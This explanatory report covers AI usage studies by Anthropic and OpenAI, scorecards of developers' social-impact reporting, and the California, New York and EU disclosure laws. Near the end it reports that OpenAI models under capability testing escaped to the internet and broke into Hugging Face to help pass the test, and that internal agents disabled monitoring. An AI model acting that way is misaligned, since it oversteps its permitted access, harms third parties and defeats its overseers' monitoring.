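Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what kinds of work people do with Claude. A classifier matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and then to the occupation in which people usually do that task. If a teacher asks Claude to debug a website, the conversation counts towards programming. The index therefore can't reliably identify users' occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's latest survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

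For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added measures by asking Claude set questions about transcripts, including whether each use was for work, education or personal purposes. The newest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), covers a period in spring 2026 that includes the US tax deadline. It samples conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition drew on a single week.

About 35% of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, were personal on weekdays, rising to just under 50% at weekends. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). People delegated more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

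Anthropic also linked usage to a survey for the first time. It compared about 9,700 respondents' views on AI and work with up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work tasks by then. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than people who worked through tasks with it.

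The respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, so most people who had tried Claude and given up would be missing.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of the seven authors had positions at OpenAI, and three of those six also held university posts. The seventh was David Deming, an economist at Harvard, and Harvard's ethics board approved the study.

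The sample covers adults on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes people who opted out of having their messages used for training, people who said they were under 18, users who weren't logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. The study therefore provides little evidence about abuse, and its finding that 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching leaves out most schoolchildren.

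No researcher saw the messages. An OpenAI tool removed personal details, and then a small model, GPT-5-mini, assigned most of the labels, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To study occupations, the researchers used a "data clean room", a system that let them run approved calculations on combined data without seeing the records. An outside partner checked their code and allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users, so an occupation with fewer users could appear only as part of a broader group.

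By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of ChatGPT messages, and writing and seeking information for about 24% each. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew faster.

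OpenAI has turned the study into a regular series called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers July 2024 to September 2026. The series uses a million messages a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%. Work-related messages, counted across all topics, made up 32.2% of the total.

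In the 2025 study, the share of ChatGPT use classed as seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, while in Signals it rose from 16.7% to only 18.3% over the same months, although OpenAI used the same labelling instructions. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release for the difference.

The study's most striking trend mostly disappears in OpenAI's own later data, and sampling alone doesn't seem to explain why. Someone who looks up a fact may send one message, so drawing one message from every conversation gives quick look-ups more weight than drawing from all messages would. That could explain why the study's figure was higher in 2025, but the same effect should have made it higher in 2024, when it was lower.

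### How a coding question becomes a statistic

OpenAI's ChatGPT study found that computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. If someone pastes a JavaScript error into ChatGPT and asks what went wrong, whether that message counts toward the 4.2% depends on several choices in the study's design.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and companies' Enterprise accounts from their study of ChatGPT use. In their sample, technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. They suggest that programmers may have moved to specialised tools. Coding with OpenAI's models could therefore have grown even though its share of ChatGPT messages fell.

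The unit of count affects the results. A 40-message debugging session supplies one message to the sample, as does a conversation with a single recipe request. Counting messages or hours would give the session more weight.

GPT-5-mini then assigns each message to one of 24 categories. A request to explain an error might count as programming or tutoring, and people also disagree about such cases. Three reviewers labelled 149 public messages by broad topic. Agreement was 0.47 between pairs of reviewers and 0.56 between the model and the most common human label, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model chose technical help less often than people did, so human labelling would probably have produced a somewhat higher figure for coding.

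Finally, Chatterji and colleagues report that programming accounts for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. They contrast this with an early Economic Index study, in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations were about programming. Technical help, which also includes mathematics and data analysis, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025, so the choice of denominator explains only part of the gap. Claude probably attracts more programmers, and the Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

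The two companies also define work differently. OpenAI's labelling model has two categories, work and non-work, while Anthropic has a third for coursework. A student's programming exercise would presumably count as non-work at OpenAI but as coursework at Anthropic. OpenAI's 73% for non-work use and Anthropic's 35% to 50% for personal use therefore measure different things.

None of this makes the 4.2% figure wrong, but it doesn't show that few people code with OpenAI's models. Even 4.2% of the 2.6 billion messages people sent each day in June 2025 would be about 110 million.

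The choice of denominator can also make a finding sound bigger. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), another OpenAI report, studied how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. These tasks made up 16.8% of all work messages, but 43.5% after excluding generic work such as writing emails and summarising text, which was 61.5% of the sample. Exame used the larger figure in its headline, *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* ("ChatGPT erases boundaries between jobs in 43.5% of tasks", 2026), and explained the smaller one in the article.

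### From use to effect

Chin and Richmond counted messages, and Exame points out that they did not measure whether anyone used the results or whether the results were any good. A designer who asks ChatGPT for a sales plan may be doing work that a salesperson used to do, but may also have written sales plans before without help, or may never use this one. To show that AI is changing who does what, Chin and Richmond would also need to know how often people did each other's work before ChatGPT.

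Some conclusions in the 2025 study go beyond its data. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting decisions. Part of their evidence is that a classifier rated conversations where people asked for information or advice more highly than others. But the classifier barely agreed with human reviewers, scoring 0.14 on the scale described above. When users had given an answer a thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to rate the exchange good as bad. Users' own ratings also favoured these conversations, which is better evidence, though people can like advice that turns out to be wrong.

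Anthropic's survey gets closer to measuring effects because it asks people about them. Most respondents (68%) felt that they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily were no less likely to feel this way. That is mildly reassuring, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, people may not notice their skills fading. Anthropic also can't rule out that enthusiasts both delegate more and expect better results. The link between delegation and optimism held when the researchers controlled for how long people had used Claude, but that is a fairly weak measure of enthusiasm.

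The next table compares what usage data can reveal about four kinds of effect with what it would take to measure them.

| Effect | What usage data can show | What would measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Which occupations' tasks people bring to a model | Pay records of similar workers with and without access |
| Learning | How many messages ask for tutoring | Test scores of students randomly given a tutor or not |
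| Dependence | How long and how often people chat | Follow-up of people randomly assigned to different kinds or amounts of use |
| Politics | How many people ask about elections | Knowledge and opinions before and after use, with a comparison group |

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a usage study with an experiment. For the usage study, they used classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. For the experiment, they recruited nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other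 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The effects of voice were mixed and depended on people's emotional state at the start and how long they used ChatGPT. Very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, both in the experiment and among ordinary users.

The link between heavy use and dependence is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it beyond the minimum. Heavy use may make people dependent, or people prone to dependence may use it more. The experiment also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can compare voice with text but can't show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot. It is still better evidence about dependence than the 1.9% figure for personal conversations, even though OpenAI ran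 it with a far smaller sample than in its usage studies.

Outside economists can measure some effects of chatbots without access to a company's conversations. Chatterji and colleagues mention work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who combined large surveys of chatbot use with official Danish labour-market data. Such studies include data on outcomes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have, but they rely on people to report their own use.

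### Comparison with a formal impact assessment

Usage studies begin after people have started using a product, too late to serve as a formal impact assessment. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues explain in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) that such an assessment usually covers a system's benefits as well as its risks.

| Question | Usage study | Formal impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The company | The organisation responsible for the system, within any legal requirements |
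| Do affected groups take part? | Users supply the data and may answer a survey | They can, if the organisation invites them |
| Does it come before the decision? | No | It should |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, if the company publishes its methods | Only if they can see the assessment and the evidence behind it |

An impact assessment also has to cover people who are affected by the product but don't use it. If a landlord uses Claude to screen tenants, Anthropic's index might record this as a property manager's task. The data would not include the rejected tenants, though they are among the first people an assessor should consider.

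Assessing societal impact works best for a specific use. Bogucka and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to document the effects of a particular use. They describe a use by its purpose, the organisation deploying it, the people it affects, the AI's capability and the sector. OpenAI can't specify these details for everything people do with ChatGPT, but an employer or a school could for its own planned use, though it would need information from OpenAI about the model.

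Frontier companies have published some material of this kind. Microsoft has released the template its staff use for impact assessments, so outsiders can see the questions but not the answers for a given product. In 2019 Google published a summary of a human-rights assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy, on a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. The assessment was manageable because the tool had one narrow purpose. System cards also cover some of the same elements, such as risks and safeguards, but they mostly assess a model's abilities and behaviour rather than how a particular use affects people.

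Because a general-purpose chatbot has so many uses, a company could draw on its usage studies to choose which ones to assess. About a tenth of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study asked for tutoring or teaching, which would justify an assessment of education alone. Teachers, parents and students could help set the questions before the next major product change. The assessment could also cover what conversation counts leave out, such as bias between groups of students.

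People who are asked to take part also need documents they can follow. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a full assessment report or a short card with the main points, then asked them to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. However, the experiment only tested responses to a finished assessment, and affected groups have more influence if they join while the organisation is still deciding what to examine.

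### Private data and control over the questions

The companies' data can correct serious mistakes about how people use AI. An outside estimate based largely on posts in online forums ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. But people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed their grammar, and only OpenAI could count both kinds of ChatGPT conversation. The 1.9% figure in its study makes that ranking very unlikely for ChatGPT, even if the real figure is several times higher. It might be somewhat higher, because the model that classified messages used the broader "self-expression" label less often than human reviewers did.

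A small share of messages can still involve many people or have serious effects. At June 2025 volume, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. For this reason, OpenAI counted users as well as messages in its later estimates of mental-health distress.

OpenAI also chose the categories. Chatterji and colleagues adapted their list of topics from one that OpenAI's research teams used to track which capabilities people wanted. A single category covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, with examples that include losing weight and shaping eyebrows. A public-health researcher can't tell from the published shares how many people ask ChatGPT about symptoms, although OpenAI could run the same pipeline with a new label.

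OpenAI released most of its labelling instructions and the labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages, so other researchers can check how the model classifies those messages. They can't check whether it classifies private ChatGPT messages equally well or whether OpenAI drew the sample correctly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) also invites researchers to combine Signals data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries with other economic figures. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* for an earlier version of the data cautions that some of the finer breakdowns rest on few messages and vary more.

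Researchers could use those data to test whether jobs changed faster in countries where people used ChatGPT more for a certain task. But a correlation between countries would be weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, and researchers could study only the activities OpenAI chose to count.

OpenAI could give outside researchers more control by letting them analyse labelled conversations in a clean room like the one used in the 2025 study, with the same minimum of 100 users per result. It would have to commit in advance to running any analysis that met the privacy rules, including ones whose results might embarrass it.

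## What reports leave out about social impact: outside counts

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about what people ask their models to do, but much less about the electricity the models use or the pay of the people who label training data. Readers of one company's documents can easily miss such omissions, so several outside groups have checked many companies against the same list of topics. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside other companies'.

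### Seven topics, scored from 0 to 3

The study covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular use. The table gives the study's seven topics, the share of release reports that covered each one at all, and the number of results from outsiders. There are far more results than sources because one paper can test many models.

| Topic | Example of what a report could cover | Release reports with any coverage | Third-party results |
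|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Whether the model associates a group with a harmful trait | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech or culturally offensive images | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Whether the model works worse in some languages | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | Electricity use and carbon emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | Whether the model reveals personal data it memorised | 17% | 162 |
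| Financial costs | The cost of training and running the model | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or review harmful content | 8% | 0 |

A report scores 0 on bias if it mentions no evaluation of bias. It scores 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for bias", and 2 for a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, with little explanation. To score 3, it has to describe the test, including the data and the measure used, well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it.

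The scoring rules differ slightly for environmental impact and financial cost. A developer scores 1 for listing its chips and training time, because a reader could use them to estimate the impact and cost. It scores 2 for giving an actual figure and 3 for also showing how it calculated the figure.

Sixteen volunteers scored the items. Two people independently scored a sample of 390, and they agreed exactly on 85% and to within one point on 96%. The scores are therefore a fairly reliable record of what the documents contain.

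### How large is the gap?

First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. Third-party reporting was more detailed, but these averages exaggerate the difference. A release report received a 0 for every topic it skipped, whereas an outside study counted only towards the topics it evaluated, so a paper on stereotypes did not receive a 0 for leaving out carbon emissions.

In the published data, the 186 release reports have 1,302 scores, of which 873 are zeros. The averages for different kinds of developer imply that release reports alone scored about 0.56 overall, compared with 0.77 when later publications are included. The nonzero scores in release reports average about 1.7, so when developers covered a topic, they typically gave something between a vague remark and a bare result.

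The choice of outside sources also favours the third parties. Reuel and colleagues searched for papers and kept only peer-reviewed ones, though they added some that team members knew about. Reviewers usually insist that authors describe their methods, so high scores for detail are unsurprising. About half of the third-party results also concern one topic, sensitive content.

Outside researchers can't fill every gap. They can test a model for stereotypes by prompting it, but they can't find out that way what the company paid its data labellers. Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered labour at all, and no outside source did. Environmental impact can be nearly as hard to study from outside when a company runs its models only on its own or rented servers. The study includes 101 third-party results on sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none on their environmental impact, and Anthropic's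 nine release reports all scored 0 on that topic.

Some information comes out later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also appeared well after those models were released. Late figures help researchers, but not customers who have already chosen a model.

### The decline in environmental reporting

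Reuel and colleagues found that environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Their quarterly figures average 1.7 in 2022, roughly 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. Reporting seems to have dropped twice, and the larger drop came before the date they give.

The 2022 average covers only 17 models, so a few careful reports could have raised it, and many of the later models came from other developers. But reporting also declined within companies. Meta gave detailed accounts of bias tests for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the study. Bias reporting across all developers recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out that quarter.

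Google had the highest average of any developer, at 1.30. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. All three xAI reports scored 0 on everything. These averages weight old and new reports equally, so they are a poor guide to what a company publishes now. Meta's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from one topic, environmental costs, where Meta averaged 2.75. Without that topic, the lead shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.1.

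### The developers' reasons

The researchers also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why reporting was so thin. Their list shows five people at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation, though they describe the interviews as being with model developers.

An interviewee who worked on model design at a company said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The interviewee also said the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another company employee called the environment a "touchy subject" on which firms stay silent to avoid looking bad. An academic said business customers worry about embarrassment, which makes toxic output a higher priority than bias. This fits the counts, in which half the release reports covered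 sensitive content and only a third covered bias.

Interviewees also described practical obstacles. Some topics lack good tests, and one nonprofit did not have enough research staff. Some cloud providers won't tell a developer where a data centre is, which makes it hard to convert electricity use into emissions.

These obstacles may explain why companies report so little on privacy and labour, but not why environmental reporting has declined, because developers used to publish those figures and the methods still exist. The commercial and political reasons are more convincing explanations for that decline. The interviews are weak evidence of how common any reason is. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and the interview guide called for showing each person charts of the trends before asking for an explanation.

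### What the scores can't measure

Like the STREAM standard for biology tests, these scores measure how well a test is reported, not how good it is. Reuel and colleagues note that a bias test that includes only two genders could get a 3 if the developer described it fully.

The study also leaves out effects on society, such as changes in inequality, public trust or who holds power. The authors argue that these effects depend on how people use a model, while the seven topics can be studied before anyone uses it. As a result, the study gives Anthropic no credit for its Economic Index. The searches ended in October 2025, so the study covers no system cards from 2026.

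Some authors work at organisations whose models they scored, including Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to every organisation. Hugging Face averaged 0.43 and EleutherAI 0.61, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Three other scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies more broadly, on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The 13 companies scored 41 on average, 17 points less than the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

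The 17-point fall comes from comparing different sets of indicators and companies. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Four companies also joined the index with low scores. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers pulled the average down by about eight points. Some companies still clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not for its model in 2025.

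Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and focuses on what they publish after releasing a model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, rates progress in words and rates the leaders on each practice separately from everyone else. It found significant progress among the leaders in sharing usage information, which it takes to include use by region and sector and the total time people spend chatting. For everyone else, it describes progress as "limited" in one part of the report's summary and "moderate" in another.

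Partnership on AI also found that companies report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. It found that companies had published nothing on the abuse of workers or how they source labour. This is consistent with the 8% in Reuel and colleagues' study, although the two groups looked at different kinds of document.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the only one of the four that mainly judges conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including safety frameworks, test results, military contracts and lobbying. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI came second with 2.28 on a scale where an A is 4, and the institute lists that score as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

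### Why the rankings differ

The table compares eight companies on the three scorecards that give individual results. IBM's 0.71 is the average of its seven topic scores. A dash means the scorecard did not include the company.

| Company | Reuel and colleagues (0 to 3) | Wan and colleagues (0 to 100) | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | Middle group | D+ |
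| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 32 | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Middle group | C or C+ |
| IBM | 0.71 | 95 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Middle group | C+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Bottom group | F |
| xAI | 0 | 14 | F |

The middle group averaged 36 and the bottom group 15. Within the middle group, Anthropic scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, but Reuel and colleagues ranked it below all three.

xAI and Mistral do badly everywhere, since a company that publishes very little will score poorly under almost any definition of good reporting. The rankings differ much more for companies that publish a lot, because each group of researchers looks for different things. Anthropic publishes little about the seven topics in Reuel and colleagues' study. But the Future of Life Institute's experts credited it with a detailed safety framework, and with publishing both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives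 its models) and a specification of how they should behave.

The researchers also disagree about what counts as an answer. Suppose a company trains a model on rented servers, names its cloud provider, and says that only the provider knows the carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues would give the company the point for emissions, because it has been open about what it doesn't know. They generally do the same if a contract forbids disclosure. Reuel and colleagues would give the company's statement a 0, because a reader couldn't use it to estimate emissions. Their scoring guide also gives a 0 to a developer that admits it ran no evaluation, though they never came across such a case.

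Wan and colleagues' rule suits a measure of how open a company is, since a developer can't publish what its supplier won't tell it. But under this rule, a score of 95 doesn't necessarily represent 95 useful facts. Reuel and colleagues' rule is better for finding out how much carbon the industry emits.

A single sentence in a developer's report can also account for small differences in Reuel and colleagues' averages. A developer that lists only its chips and training time scores 1 on both environmental and financial costs, for an average of 0.29, just below Mistral's 0.32.

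IBM's results differ so much partly because the researchers used different documents. IBM wrote a report for Wan and colleagues that addressed their 100 indicators. Reuel and colleagues scored two IBM releases using material IBM had published when the models came out, and IBM had no reason to organise that material around their seven topics.

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgement. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call would reasonably want a different grade.

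Mistral objected to coming last, telling the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral is known for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is partly reasonable for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, because a company can't control what people do to a model on their own computers. But an open developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as a closed one, and Mistral had published neither. Mistral was also in the bottom group in the Transparency Index, even though open developers scored higher on average. For that index, however, Wan and colleagues assessed one of Mistral's closed models.

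### Do scorecards encourage box-ticking?

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that drawing attention to gaps could encourage superficial compliance. A company that wants a better score may publish whatever earns points, even if readers learn little from it.

The history of the Transparency Index provides some evidence for this worry. Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities very broadly, but now it must list the abilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

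Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. After companies saw their draft scores for 2025 and replied, the average rose by almost ten points. Some replies corrected the researchers' mistakes, so the rise doesn't show how much new information the public gained. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

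The 2024 edition provides contrary evidence. Companies published new information on about 17 indicators each. Some of it was of modest value, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data. But several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main model, and on what hardware. Outsiders can use this information to estimate energy use and cost, even if the company released it only to improve its score.

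Companies are now more likely to ignore the index than to game it. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report. In 2025, seven of 23 did, and Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a firm that sells to businesses. The Future of Life Institute received survey answers from five of nine companies, and xAI did not respond for the first time since the first edition.

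The stricter indicators may have discouraged some companies from taking part, though the figures can't show that they did. If so, researchers must choose between easy questions that companies can answer without revealing much and hard ones that they may refuse to answer. Wan and colleagues partly avoided this choice by scoring six companies without their help, using public documents and an AI agent to search for material. For the average company, the agent found something the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed something they had found on eight. People still had to check its results, but searches like this make it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny by refusing to answer. They don't help with topics on which most companies have published nothing, such as labellers' pay.

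## Laws that require publication: California, New York and the European Union

Until recently, a company could release a model first and document it later. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. In between, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote in July that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not yet see the results.

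California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now prohibits such delays for models above a certain size. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report before or when it makes a new model available to others. Calling the release experimental would probably not have exempted Google, because the law makes an exception only when a developer shares a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, and Gemini's subscribers were using it for their own purposes.

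### What each law requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For each such model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish the required information in a system card.

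Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The law narrowly defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

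The law does not specify how a company should test for these risks. California State Assembly staff noted in an analysis of the bill that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could therefore comply by publishing a report that would score badly on STREAM, the reporting standard for biology tests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further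 rules, so New York's requirements may not stay so close to California's.

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. SB 53 does not require this, though a separate California law does. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

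| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | All general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties generally above 10^25 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and release report | Safety framework and release report | Summary of training content, plus summaries of the framework and model report if needed to deal with systemic risk |
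| What only an authority gets | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident notices | Incident reports | Full framework and model report, incident reports, and technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Similar | Commercial sensitivity and the effectiveness of safeguards |
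| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

In the EU, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

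California and the EU differ mainly in who receives the detailed risk assessment. In California, companies must publish at least a summary with every covered release. Under the EU Code, companies give a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European regulator may therefore know much more about a model than its Californian counterpart, even though the public is entitled to less information in the EU than in California.

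### GPT-5.6 under the California rules

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of how SB 53 works in practice, assuming OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy it wrote to meet legal requirements, in May 2026. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June and the full model in July, with a system card for each.

OpenAI must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months, though a company can set another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

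In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced safeguards. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), state attorneys general cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder.

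A developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Did the July hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
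| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Control was lost, but with no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but exploiting a software flaw may not be deception |

The hack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI announced the hack voluntarily on 21 July. The unreleased model didn't need a release report either, because OpenAI had not made it available to anyone else.

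Even if the hack had qualified, the public might have learned little, because the notice would have been confidential. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's own announcement contained more detail. The EU Code defines serious incidents more broadly. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

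OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This finding comes closer to the fourth kind of incident. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also notified the state. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised yearly totals in 2027, which may show whether companies have reported anything.

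In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits that description. In November, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom went further, recommending that companies report more kinds of incident and that the reporting deadline be cut from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

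### Powerful models below the threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model solely by the computing power used to train it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

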